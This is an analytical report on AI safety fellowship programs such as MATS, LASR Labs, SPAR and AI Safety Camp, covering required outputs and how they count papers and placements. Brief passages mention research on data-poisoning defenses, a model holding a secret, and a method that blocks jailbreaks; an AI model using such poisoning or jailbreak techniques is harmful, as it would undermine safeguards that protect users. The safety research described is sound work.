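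The word "substantial" gives OpenAI some room to judge the quality of the result. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't ask for a public output, though it prefers work that is relevant to the broader research community. Fellows use public models and similar resources and have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, which probably makes it easier to publish their results without revealing company secrets.

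Google DeepMind researchers supervise fellows in other organizations' programs, including LASR Labs. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes a stream in London whose possible projects include an experiment on a model with a secret and datasets for studying defenses against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. A fellow who spends ten weeks building such a dataset would still explain it in a research plan and on a poster, even if no paper followed.

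### Null results

Some projects produce a clear but disappointing result, and *A is for Absorption* is partly a paper of this kind. Chanin and colleagues compared many autoencoders and found that none matched a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem. The finding was publishable because the team could explain where the method went wrong.

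An inconclusive failure is harder to write up. Suppose a LASR team works on the lie detector from the earlier example. By the seventh week of research, its classifier labels 90% of statements correctly on one model and 52% on a second, where guessing would give 50%. The team tested the second model on only 100 statements, so the true accuracy there could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. The classifier may be useless on the second model, or it may work a little.

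The team could spend one of its five remaining weeks enlarging the test to 2,500 statements. If the accuracy stayed at 52%, the plausible range would shrink to about 50 to 54%, and the team could report with some confidence that the method had failed on the second model. It would then have four weeks to look for a mistake in the code, test one explanation and finish the manuscript. LASR doesn't set a separate rule for null results, but its stated requirement doesn't exclude this paper. The team could post it as a preprint without having to persuade a reviewer that the failure was interesting.

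The same team would have an easier choice at Anthropic today, because a careful blog post about the failure would count as a public output. The post alone would not have met the 2024 aim. At OpenAI, the 2,500 statements might count as a dataset if other researchers could use them.

Requiring a paper from everyone may still lead a team with an unclear result to overstate it, because a paper with a clear conclusion is easier to finish. LASR asks applicants for "transparent reasoning", and a supervisor who reads the draft closely can insist on it.

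### A project that needs a fifth month

LASR projects last 13 weeks, so a team whose idea needs five months has to find a smaller result that it can defend by the end. It might submit a preprint about one model in April and add the second in June, since authors can revise preprints. LASR's call offers no extension, but LASR reports that many former fellows have continued working with their supervisors. *A is for Absorption* was revised and improved for more than a year.

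This works best when the project has a natural halfway point. A team that needs three months to build a simulated company and two more to run AI agents in it would have only the simulation to write about after 12 weeks. LASR fellows can reduce this risk in week 0 by asking what each project would have produced by then if everything took twice as long as planned.

Anthropic offers its fellows four months "with possible extension", so a fellow whose project needs a fifth month can ask for it but may not get it. The six months planned in 2024 would have covered the whole project. OpenAI's fellowship lasts 21 weeks, or nearly five months, so a fellow there could probably finish the same project on time if she chose it quickly.

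### Tools and datasets

Some projects produce software that is more useful than the paper. In one Anthropic project, fellows developed a way to trace some of the steps a language model takes towards an answer, and then released the software. Other researchers can use it without reading the paper. It lets them draw these traces for the models it supports, change parts of a model's internal activity and see how the output changes.

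Anthropic also lists the benchmark SLEIGHT-bench and Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test how other models behave, among its fellows' published work. Another fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls the method a key component of the protections on its more capable models. Other companies could learn how the method works from a paper, but Anthropic's own users benefited because the company had built it into a product.

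LASR teams can build tools, as the absorption team did with its website, but they also have to write a paper about them. If the paper takes three of the 12 weeks, the team has a quarter less time to build the tool, fix bugs and write instructions for users. But to write the paper, the team has to explain what the tool measures and test whether it does so correctly, and users of a safety benchmark need to know both. If a small piece of software is obviously useful to anyone who tries it, the team would probably do better to spend those three weeks improving it.

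## SPAR and AI Safety Camp: reports and presentations from part-time teams

SPAR asks its fellows for written reports during the project, and AI Safety Camp asks for a short talk at the end. Both ask for less than a manuscript because a team that works ten hours a week can't easily set aside three weeks to write one. Some teams in both programs also write papers, often after the program ends.

### SPAR's written reports

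SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2024) lists a midterm report due on April 12 and a final report due on May 31. The earliest projects ended on May 20, so those teams had 11 days to write up their results. SPAR also scheduled separate feedback reports, with the last due on June 3, probably so that participants could comment on how the project had gone.

In spring 2025, SPAR required two reports and made a poster optional. SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* (2025) justifies this rule by the value of "legible outputs", meaning work that someone who hadn't followed the project could read and understand. A mentee can show the report to a future supervisor. The mentor, who spends only 2 to 10 hours a week on the project, gets a record of work by people who may soon leave. The listing *Mentor*, with a deadline of July 15, 2025, repeats the rule in the same words,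 so SPAR probably kept it for the fall round.

In *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, SPAR asks for "regular written reports" for spring 2026 and doesn't mention a midterm or final report. Fellows must still write, though perhaps not to the same two deadlines. The change could affect what they write, because a final report has to explain how the project turned out, while a progress report can end with a list of things to try next.

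The mentor and SPAR's staff are the most likely readers of the reports. SPAR told mentees it would "facilitate" the midterm and final reports, which suggests that its staff at least collected them. SPAR doesn't promise in these calls to publish the reports, so a fellow who wants an employer to see one would probably have to send it herself.

Suppose four SPAR fellows work on the lie detector from the earlier example. In their midterm report, they write that the classifier works on one model and that they will test it on a second. Two weeks later, it fails on the second model. They can meet the requirement by describing the failure in their final report, even if they never find the cause. SPAR lets them decide whether to turn the report into a forum post. That might take a few evenings, because they would have to add background their mentor already knew and explain the experiments to strangers.

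### Demo Day

SPAR's poster session has grown, while its reports have changed much less. In spring 2024, SPAR had only tentatively planned a poster session, for June 1. A year later it held Demo Day, where some fellows also gave lightning talks.

For its event on May 11, 2025, SPAR (2025) promised more than 45 projects in the announcement's summary and more than 40 further down. The event's page listed 43 (SPAR, 2025). For the December 13, 2025 event, SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects on the sign-up form and more than 90 in the announcement (SPAR). By any of these figures, the number of projects roughly doubled in seven months.

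The figure available for 2026 is the 130-plus projects SPAR offered in spring. It isn't directly comparable, because SPAR gave it before mentors had chosen mentees, and a mentor may take nobody. If most of the projects went ahead and presented, the 2026 event was larger than the one in December.

Nearly every project may have taken part in Demo Day even when the poster was optional. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 80 projects in the fall 2025 round, about as many as SPAR advertised for its Demo Day. But SPAR may have advertised every project, including some that didn't prepare a poster.

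The December schedule allotted 90 minutes to the posters, so a visitor who spent ten minutes at each could have seen nine of the 90. The lightning talks had an hour, or 40 seconds per project if every project had been presented. Most fellows therefore had to rely on a poster that visitors could understand quickly, and they could answer questions about whatever it left out.

SPAR gives fellows some reasons to prepare well. In May 2025 it offered $2,000 for the best poster, $1,000 each for second and third place, $2,000 for the best lightning talk and $1,000 for the runner-up. These prizes add up to the $7,000 that SPAR mentions to later applicants in *Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI*. The career fair is probably a stronger reason. MATS and METR, which tests what AI models can do, attended both events, and in December SPAR's participants had half an hour with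 the organizations before the public came in.

These incentives reward a clear presentation on a fixed day, and a small result that fellows understand will often look better than a larger one they are still trying to understand. But they don't have to claim that the research is finished. The May event took place six days before the round officially ended, so fellows could still check an objection a visitor raised.

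### AI Safety Camp's project leads

AI Safety Camp reviews a project mainly before it starts. For its 11th edition, it asked prospective leads to fill in a proposal template and guaranteed a call with an organizer to anyone who applied by September 28. Leads could revise their proposals until October 19, and the organizers judged only the revised version. They told leads they didn't expect "a fully formed research plan", and they didn't prescribe a paper, a post or any other product.

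The proposal has some of the same uses as the research plan at MATS, but the lead writes it about three months before the team begins. Newcomers apply to a project whose goal someone else has already chosen, so they get less practice in choosing a question than MATS fellows but can start work sooner.

This arrangement suits the camp because its projects include both technical research and campaigns to stop AI development, and a single required format would fit some of them badly. It also needs few staff. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, two people ran the ninth edition for 159 participants, and they could hardly have graded a report from everyone. The camp still plans to concentrate its scrutiny at the start. In its funding appeal for a 12th edition, it says it wants to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously when leads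 apply.

The leads of the 11th edition had very different products in mind. AI Safety Camp (2025) published their plans:

- Sean Herrington expected a LessWrong post, or a series of them, on the assumptions behind arguments that AI could cause human extinction.
- Joel Christoph promised a simulation of a market in permits for large AI training runs, with reusable code, a short working paper and a checklist for regulators.
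- Ananthi Al Ramiah wanted to write a playbook for public campaigns about the use of AI, based on past social movements and new survey experiments.
- Dr Waku, who makes videos about AI safety, planned a YouTube channel for short videos and hoped to reach 1,000 subscribers.
- Jonathan Kallay wanted to increase consumers' influence over AI companies, starting with company scorecards, but left the actual plan for the team to negotiate.

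The YouTube team could make every video it had planned and still miss its goal, because it can't control how many people subscribe to its channel. A team has more control over whether it finishes a playbook or publishes code by April.

All these teams can give a talk about their work, and the camp has ended with talks for several years. In April 2024, teams spoke for ten minutes each on Zoom, in five blocks of five or six talks followed by small-group discussions. AI Safety Camp recorded the talks and let anyone join. It warned visitors that some projects had changed since they were planned and that a few teams had cancelled theirs.

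In 2025 the talks moved to MAISU, the Minimal AI Safety Unconference, an online event where anybody can add a session to the schedule. According to the announcement, *MAISU*, the organizers ask all camp teams to present, which is a little weaker than requiring them to do so to complete the program. Teams from the camp's 11th edition had lightning-talk sessions at the next MAISU, held from April 24 to 27, 2026, according to *MAISU 2026*.

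### The outputs of the tenth edition

AI Safety Camp ran its tenth edition from January to April 2025 and posted a list of the outputs on September 5. The list contains 27 projects, with a short summary of each and links to what the team produced. The summaries are good evidence of how varied the work was, but weaker evidence of how many papers came out of it, because many teams describe their research without saying how they wrote it up.

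The table below counts each project once, in the first row that fits its summary. A paper counts only if the team had already written or submitted it. A dataset or tool counts only if the team treats it as a result, not just as equipment for its own experiments.

| Form of output | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 3 | How language models use punctuation |
| Report on unfinished research | 1 | Models trained on series of numbers |
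| Dataset, software or prototype | 4 | A collection of attempts to jailbreak models |
| Course or campaign | 2 | A course on legal liability for AI |
| Experiments, with no product named | 8 | Brain signals compared with a model's internal activity |
| Theory, policy or strategy, with no product named | 9 | Whether giving AI systems rights could make people safer |

Only ten of the 27 summaries name a product, so three is the minimum number of papers. Teams in the last two rows may also have written papers and linked to them. At least three of those teams wrote summaries that read like a paper's abstract, including one on whether language models update their beliefs consistently with Bayes' theorem. Counting those would bring the total to six. Another team, which wanted to build an "ideally virtuous" AI system, planned to publish "three or more papers". Counting three planned papers as well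 would bring the total to nine.

For the punctuation paper, a team of four intervened in the internal activity of several models to see how much the models relied on punctuation marks. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, relied on them heavily across several layers, the successive stages in which a model processes text. A DeepSeek model did so in only one layer, and Google's Gemma did not in any. The team also swapped layers around to study how models handle conditional statements and statements about "all" or "some" of a group. By September the team had submitted the paper to AAAI, a large AI conference, but AI Safety Camp didn't report a decision.

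A much larger team of 23 people produced a report on intermediate results. They studied models that were trained on numbers instead of words and had to predict the next number in a series or work out the equation behind it. The team chose this task because it is easier to define precisely than language. They built several methods for examining the models and noticed a pattern that looked like the calculation of a derivative, the rate at which a quantity changes. They called this finding preliminary and planned to keep testing it. A report suits such a result because other researchers can learn about the pattern while the team is still checking whether it is real.

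Eight people created the course on legal liability. They wanted to show policymakers, lawyers and researchers where existing law could fail when companies use AI in high-stakes fields, and to propose ways of dividing responsibility. Peer reviewers could check some of the legal reasoning, but the team would need students, and probably a test at the end, to find out whether the course teaches well.

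Measuring the results of the flyering campaign would be even harder. Its two members handed out flyers several days a week for three months and say they talked to thousands of people in San Francisco. That gives a rough idea of their effort and reach but doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

Some teams used the list to report failures. A team of seven studied the part of a model's activity that sparse autoencoders fail to capture. It got stuck while training a more elaborate tool and proposed a next step instead. Another of its experiments was inconclusive. AI Safety Camp allowed the team to present what it had and leave the question open, whereas a LASR team would still have had to write a paper from the material.

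### The hours behind an output

A fellow who works 10 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 120 hours, compared with 480 at 40 hours a week. Part-time projects tend to have several fellows, so the gap in total hours between part-time and full-time projects is often smaller.

Kairos counted 309 mentees in fall 2025, or nearly four per project. The projects on SPAR's May 2025 page had a median of three mentees, but six had only one, and the two largest had 17 and 24. The table uses an assumed 10 hours a week for every part-time fellow, although SPAR lets mentees choose anything from 5 to 20.

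| Who does the work | People | Hours a week each | Total over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part-time fellow | 1 | 10 | 120 |
| Average SPAR project, fall 2025 | 3.9 | 10 | About 460 |
| One full-time fellow | 1 | 40 | 480 |
| LASR team of four | 4 | 40 | 1,920 |
| Largest team in AI Safety Camp's tenth edition | 23 | 10 | 2,760 |

An average SPAR project thus takes about as much labor as one full-time fellow's project, and about a quarter as much as a LASR team's paper. Not all the programs last 12 weeks. By the dates in AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, its projects ran for 14 weeks, so each member had about 140 hours at ten hours a week. That weekly figure is recent, and in 2024 the camp asked for at least five hours. At five hours a week, the team of 23 would have worked 1,380 hours in 12 weeks, still almost three times as many as one full-time fellow.

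That team ended with preliminary results, so hours alone are a poor guide to what a team can finish. Some work has to happen in order, such as running an experiment before interpreting it, and 23 people need a lot of time to tell one another what they have done.

Fixed overhead also takes a larger share of a short week. Suppose every fellow spends three hours a week in meetings, answering messages and remembering where she left off. Over 12 weeks, the part-time fellow has 84 hours left for research, and the full-time fellow has 444. The full-time fellow works four times as many hours in total but has more than five times as many for research.

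Writing also takes up a large share of a part-time fellow's time. MATS's two milestones would take 7 to 10% of a part-time program. Writing a paper full-time for three weeks would take one person 120 hours, which is all the time a part-time fellow has. A part-time fellow could write one only if teammates shared the work or if she continued after the program, so SPAR's short reports and AI Safety Camp's talks seem like sensible requirements.

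Part-time fellows have the same 12 calendar weeks as full-time fellows, and their projects can progress while they aren't working. A model can train overnight, and a mentor can read a draft between meetings. If a project involves a lot of waiting, a full-time fellow who works four times the hours may produce much less than four times the research.

Comparing programs by papers per fellow can mislead because part-time fellows work fewer hours. Suppose a part-time program and a full-time program each have 100 fellows. The part-time fellows work 12,000 hours in total and produce 20 papers, while the full-time fellows work 48,000 hours and produce 60. The full-time program produces three times as many papers per fellow, but its fellows work 800 hours for each paper, compared with 600 in the part-time program.

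The part-time figure would still be too low if many of the 20 teams finished their papers after the program ended. Four people who continue at 10 hours a week for another 12 weeks double the labor behind their paper. SPAR and AI Safety Camp both encourage teams that work well together to continue, so a fair comparison would have to include the hours fellows work after the program officially ends.

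## What the programs count when they report results

MATS requires a plan and a poster but, like most of the other programs, reports its results mainly as papers and jobs. A publication rate depends on what the program counts as a publication, which fellows it includes, how many of them answer its questions and how long they have had to publish. Few programs give all these details. In the table, "not given" means the program published the figure without that detail.

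| Program and figure | What counts | Out of whom | Response rate | Time since the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024: 68% | Any published alignment research, including forum posts | 72 alumni of the first four programs | 46% | A few months to over two years |
| MATS extension, 2024: about 75% | A paper, post or codebase | Unclear; the extension had 36 fellows | Unclear; 16 answered one survey and 18 another | Up to about five months |
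| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24: 77% | Ability to achieve a first-author paper at a top conference | 56 fellows | Mentors assessed 56 of 63 | None; this is a forecast |
| MATS home page, 2026: 75% | Working in the field now | Alumni, number not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic: over 80% | Producing a paper | "Previous cohorts", later a single cohort | Not given | Not given |
| LASR Labs: 90% | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security | Alumni, number not given | Not given | Not given |
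| SPAR: "most" | Leading to a published paper or preprint | Projects, number not given | Not given | Not given |

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 responses, a rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. The most recent group had finished less than a year earlier, while the first had had more than two years to publish.

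Of the respondents, 68%, or about 49 people, had published alignment research during or since MATS. Someone who produced nothing during MATS but published a paper two years later in a new job would count. The most common form was a LessWrong post, at 45%. If both percentages refer to all 72 respondents, another 23% had published only elsewhere. The share with a paper could be higher than 23%, since some people who wrote posts probably wrote papers too.

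The survey leaves out about 85 alumni. The publication rate for all alumni would be 31% if none of them had published and 85% if all of them had, but neither extreme is likely. People with a paper to report are probably more willing to fill in a survey about their careers, so my best guess is a rate somewhat below 68%, though the survey data can't confirm this.

MATS's correction to the same analysis shows how much a few answers can change a result. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, or research that makes AI systems more powerful. It later removed people who fell outside the survey's scope or had answered only in September 2024, and the figure dropped to 1.4%, which is one person. Including the two late respondents would have made it 4.1%. MATS left them out because several other alumni had also answered late, and adding only these two would have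 distorted the result.

MATS also reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This must mean 78% of the 49 respondents who had published, or about 38 people, because 78% of all 72 respondents would be about 56, more than had published anything. MATS doesn't say how many chose "probably", and a fellow who thinks she would most likely have written the paper anyway could still honestly choose "possibly".

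Ten percent of alumni said MATS sped up publication by more than six months, 14% said it did so by one to six months, and 8% said it led to a "much higher" quality of publication. Together with the 78%, these figures add up to more than 100%, so some alumni must have given more than one answer.

MATS also asked alumni about harm, including whether the program had made their publications worse. Many said no. One said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to program, and another said that the research proposal and the talk had taken "quite a bit of time away from research". Such answers are useful, but people find it hard to judge what they would have done without the program.

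MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort a similar question at the start of the program, before fellows knew how much they would get out of it. Without MATS, 24% expected to do independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% to do it with a mentor, 21% to work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% to take classes. So up to 37% of these fellows would have done alignment research anyway, though some of them might have written a different paper, or the same one more slowly.

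### One cohort, several publication rates

Suppose a program with 20 fellows ends in August. By December the fellows have posted three preprints. Four fellows wrote the first, two wrote the second, and one wrote the third alone. Five others have published only a forum post, and eight have published nothing.

If the program counts every fellow named on a paper, its publication rate is 35%. The table shows how that rate changes when the program varies one choice at a time.

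| How the program counts | Calculation | Publication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every fellow named on a paper by December | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Forum posts also count | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Only one lead author counts for each paper | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Only the 12 fellows who answer a survey count, 6 of them with a paper | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| The program waits until the next August, when 4 more fellows have papers | 11 of 20 | 55% |

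The effects of these choices can also add up. Suppose two of the four late authors had already published a forum post and the other two had published nothing. By the next August, 14 fellows have published a paper or a post. If the program sends its survey then and hears from 11 of those 14 and one fellow who hasn't published, it can truthfully report that 92% of respondents have published research.

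The publication rate among all 20 fellows can only rise as the program waits longer to measure it, but the fellows' later jobs and supervisors also contribute more to what they publish. A rate measured after four months leaves out good papers that took longer, and one measured after two years includes papers the program had little to do with. A program could avoid much of this problem by reporting both rates and saying which papers began as fellowship projects.

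### The 2024 extension and the mentors' forecasts

MATS used a broad definition of publication in its retrospective on the extension that ran from April to July 2024. It reported that around 75% of fellows had finished their research and published it "in some form". Its examples are conference papers, arXiv papers, blog posts and codebases, so putting code online would count the same as presenting at NeurIPS.

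MATS doesn't say how many people the 75% is based on. Its data came from an end-of-extension survey with 16 responses, a survey and interviews with 18 fellows about five months later, and discussions with staff. MATS warns that the samples were small and that the people who responded may differ from those who didn't.

The share of fellows with an accepted paper is even less clear, because MATS describes it in two ways. In its summary, MATS reports that 57% of the fellows who had published got their work accepted at a conference. Further down, it reports that around 57% of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. If the percentages hold for all 36 fellows, the first description means about 15 people and the second about 20.

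MATS doesn't name the conferences or distinguish workshops from main conferences. Some fellows had aimed for a workshop deadline, so the accepted papers may well include workshop papers. The data are from early December 2024, after NeurIPS had announced its decisions but before ICLR had decided on its autumn submissions.

The extension also included only 36 of the 63 fellows from the winter cohort. MATS chose them partly on the strength of their research, so they were probably more likely than the others to publish. If 75% of them did, that is 27 people, or 43% of the full cohort. The full cohort's rate would be higher if any of the fellows who left after ten weeks also published.

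MATS had asked mentors about the same cohort at the end of the main program. According to the mentors, 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could publish a first-author paper at a top conference. They thought 41% could receive a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16% could found a new AI safety research organization. All three figures are forecasts, so the 77% is not a publication rate.

The follow-up on the extension allows a rough comparison between the mentors' assessments and what fellows went on to do. The mentors' percentages correspond to about 43 fellows capable of writing a first-author paper, 23 of getting a lab job and 9 of founding an organization. By December 2024, at most about 20 extension fellows had a peer-reviewed paper, whether or not they were first author. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and then done so, though one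 had joined a lab in a technical role outside safety. One fellow had co-founded an organization, Decode Research.

The mentors may still have been right, since they were judging what fellows could do, and many fellows may have had other plans. December was also less than nine months after the main program ended, which is a short time for a top-conference paper, and the follow-up covered only half of the extension fellows. But the gap is too large for the forecast to replace a count.

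### MATS's running totals

MATS also publishes totals for all its cohorts. The table compares the totals in its call for the summer 2026 cohort (MATS), a mid-2026 version of its home page (MATS) and a later version of the page that includes research from August (MATS).

| Total | Call for summer 2026 | Home page, mid-2026 | Home page, August 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 446 | 527 | 631 |
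| Papers | 150+ | 200+ | 220+ |
| Citations | 7,400+ | Not given | 19,000+ |
| h-index | 37 | Not given | 59 |
| Alumni working in the field | About 80% | 80% | 75% |

An h-index of 59 means that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. Between the first and last columns, the number of participants grew by about 40% and citations more than doubled. Citations can grow quickly even if new fellows publish little, because other researchers keep citing papers from earlier cohorts.

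The totals work out to about one paper for every three participants, but the share of fellows who have published could be higher or lower, because fellows can co-write papers or write more than one. MATS calls the same 220 or so items "research papers" in one sentence and "research publications" in the next. It doesn't explain whether papers alumni write in later jobs count, or how much of the work has to happen at MATS.

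Some of the papers have passed demanding review. Nina Panickssery's paper on steering Llama 2, which MATS credits to her time in the program, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Johannes Treutlein published follow-up work at UAI 2023, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. MATS chose these examples for its home page, so they are weak evidence of how a typical fellow's paper fares.

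Two programs can also count the same paper. MATS featured Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian's work on blockchain contracts on its home page as a "MATS and Anthropic Fellows project". Both programs can fairly claim it, but anyone who added up their totals to estimate the fellowships' total research output would count it twice.

The reported share of alumni working in the field fell from 80% to 75%, possibly because the newer figure includes recent alumni. Ryan Kidd, answering questions for MATS about its fundraising, said that the 80% referred to alumni from before 2025, which left out recent alumni who might still have been looking for a job. MATS doesn't say whether the 75% has the same cutoff. If it doesn't, the rate could have fallen even if no older alumni left the field. For example, if 80% of 300 older alumni and 65% of 150 newer ones worked in the field, the overall rate would be 75%.

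Placement figures also depend on what counts as working in the field. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% were doing alignment work: 49% were working or interning in alignment, and 29% were doing independent research. An independent researcher may have a grant or may be living on savings while applying for one. The 49% is therefore a better measure of how many alumni had found jobs, though it includes internships.

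Results also depend on when they are measured. After the summer 2023 cohort, MATS said it was too early to judge the program's effect on careers and planned to do so 6 to 12 months after fellows had taken part. It followed up on the 2024 extension about five months after the extension ended. Of the 18 people who answered, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some related work, and 17% (three people) had no paid position. MATS treated those three cases as a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program, although some of them may have found work a few months later.

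### Anthropic, LASR Labs and SPAR

Anthropic's main publication figure is that over 80% of fellows produced papers. It first attributed this figure to "previous cohorts" and later to "one of our earlier cohorts", which is a much smaller claim. The pilot was meant to have 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 people have now taken part in the program. If the figure came from a cohort of 15, it would mean that at least 13 fellows produced papers, and it would not cover the other 185 or more participants.

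Anthropic may have corrected its first wording because it was too broad, or it may have chosen a cohort with an unusually good result. Readers can't tell, because it doesn't name the cohort or say when it did the count. It also doesn't say whether a "paper" had to be public or pass review. The company works closely with its fellows and could probably look up their papers without a survey, which would avoid missing answers, but it doesn't say whether it did.

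Counting papers instead of people makes an unusually large difference at LASR Labs. If a round had 16 fellows in four teams and every team finished, it would produce four papers. LASR could then accurately report either that all its fellows were published authors or that it had produced one paper for every four fellows. Anthropic's projects are smaller, so the same number of people could produce more papers, even if a larger share of them ended up without one.

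The number of acceptances a program reports also depends on when it counts and what it counts. *A is for Absorption* was accepted at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and at the main conference a year later. In spring 2025, LASR could have counted one workshop paper. By the end of the year, it could have counted a main-conference paper with a talk, or two acceptances for the same project. It could also have counted four fellows "accepted at NeurIPS", because the paper lists four fellows as authors.

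LASR tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it hasn't published an impact report that explains the number. "Gone on to work" could include someone who took a short contract and then left the field, while MATS counts alumni who work in it now. LASR's rounds are also small enough that in a round of 16, one person finding or losing a job would change that round's rate by about six percentage points.

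SPAR counts projects, and says that most of them lead to a published paper or preprint. This is harder to compare with the other figures because a project with four mentees counts as a success even if three of them leave and the fourth finishes the paper with the mentor. If 60% of projects led to a paper and on average half of each team became authors, only 30% of mentees would have a paper. SPAR's rate would still help mentors decide whether a project is worth proposing, but an applicant would learn more from the share of mentees who became authors.

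### The missing comparison group

In 2026, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs posted an audit on the EA Forum of 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part, such as rejected applicants. Any program that made a claim about what would have happened without it relied on asking its own participants.

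Only two programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only two published caveats alongside their main figure. One gave a full cost per outcome. None had announced before a cohort began which outcomes it would measure. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including Arb Research's count of new researchers. The audit also criticized the evidence for a $50 million grant to Kairos, which runs SPAR. That evidence was a self-described "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people, about a quarter of the number of mentees SPAR had in fall 2025 alone.

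The audit described MATS as one of the most transparent programs but used its alumni survey to illustrate the problem. In that survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might have gone into alignment research without MATS, so what MATS reports as the effect of the program could be the result of selecting motivated people.

This is a reasonable worry, though the 30% is fairly weak evidence for it. Someone willing to attend MATS without pay might still be unable to find an equally good mentor elsewhere. When MATS used similar answers to set its stipend, it pointed out that alumni were answering with hindsight, already knowing how valuable the program had been for them. The answers from the start of the winter 2023–24 program are better evidence, and there too a substantial minority expected to do alignment research anyway.

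The audit proposed comparing the last applicants a program accepted with the first it rejected. If a program ranks applicants by score, people just above and just below the cutoff should be similar on average, apart from a little luck. If the accepted applicants publish much more over the following 18 months, the program probably caused much of the difference. Evaluators call this a regression discontinuity design. They could collect much of the data without another survey, because papers and many people's jobs are public.

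Small cohorts make a program's effect hard to measure. Suppose a program compares 30 applicants from just above the cutoff with 30 from just below it, and finds that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second have published. The gap is 20 points, but with so few people the plausible range is about −5 to 45, so the program might have had no effect. With 300 people in each group, the range would shrink to about 12 to 28. The audit therefore recommended combining data from several programs.

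MATS would also have trouble defining the cutoff, because its mentors choose their own fellows. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of applicants overall, but the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Someone rejected by one mentor might have been another's first choice. An evaluator could still compare people who applied to the same mentor, but each group would be even smaller.

Kidd replied for MATS in the comments that its main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it did not aim to be responsible for every job its alumni got. He said MATS deliberately picked the strongest applicants, who would presumably have gone elsewhere if they had a better option, such as an immediate job. He quoted the 2024 survey's figures on publications that MATS had made possible or sped up, and said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

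Kidd also questioned whether an independent evaluation would be better than the ones funders already do. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. Kidd argued that few evaluators have the expertise to judge AI safety work. That may be true, but applicants and smaller donors can't check unpublished reports. When other commenters pressed him on this, he agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable if someone could assemble one.

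Another commenter suggested admitting some applicants at random. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to work only with the people they consider best. He added that MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and influential research, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long time to wait if advanced AI could arrive within a few years. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to the audit's proposal to look back at applicants MATS has already accepted or rejected. That would mostly require staff time, plus permission to reuse the applicants' data.

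If MATS aims to speed up fellows' progress, it could measure that too by comparing how long applicants just above and just below the cutoff took to publish their first paper or start their first job in the field. In a quarter of the answers to the alumni survey, alumni credited MATS with bringing a publication forward by at least a month. The comparison could show whether fellows really were months ahead of people who nearly got in.

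Several commenters pointed out that the comparison would miss the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection and may account for most of a program's impact. The auditor replied that those fellows were also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. A near-miss study would be much more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist.

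## Whether to judge a program by its papers or by its people

A program whose papers look weak can still look strong when judged by what its fellows do later. AI Safety Camp was the subject of an argument about this in January 2024. Its organizers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, were running the ninth edition as volunteers, with 130 participants in 26 projects. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), they announced that there would be no tenth edition without new funding. They quoted an early finding by Arb Research, a research consultancy, that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spent. A critic who looked at the camp's list of papers was much less impressed.

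### How Arb Research counted new researchers

Arb chose to count people because the camp is short and mostly serves newcomers. It thought the camp's largest effect was bringing in researchers who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. It surveyed participants from all editions, and 24 of them replied, about 10%. To counter the bias in who answers a survey, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. All three editions had been online, and their participants had since had enough time to publish.

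Arb looked for people who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something on it afterwards. It ignored papers from the camp project and any follow-up. It then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have moved into safety anyway.

| How Arb counted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
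| The same, without people who had earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, assuming the camp converted nobody who skipped the survey | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures. It estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp, and gave that range a 70% chance of being right. With only eight converts among 101 people, sampling error alone would justify a range about that wide, so the estimate leaves no room for mistakes in the hardest step, deciding which of the 21 would have joined the field without the camp.

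To estimate the cost per researcher, Arb assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. AI Safety Camp's fundraising appeal asked for similar amounts, $58,000 for a bare-bones edition or $313,000 for one with stipends and a third organizer. Arb's full range runs from $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher. The $12,000 figure combines the cheap camp with the 5% rate, and the $30,000 figure the expensive camp with the 10% rate. This pairing makes sense if money buys better support for the teams, but Arb had no data on whether it does.

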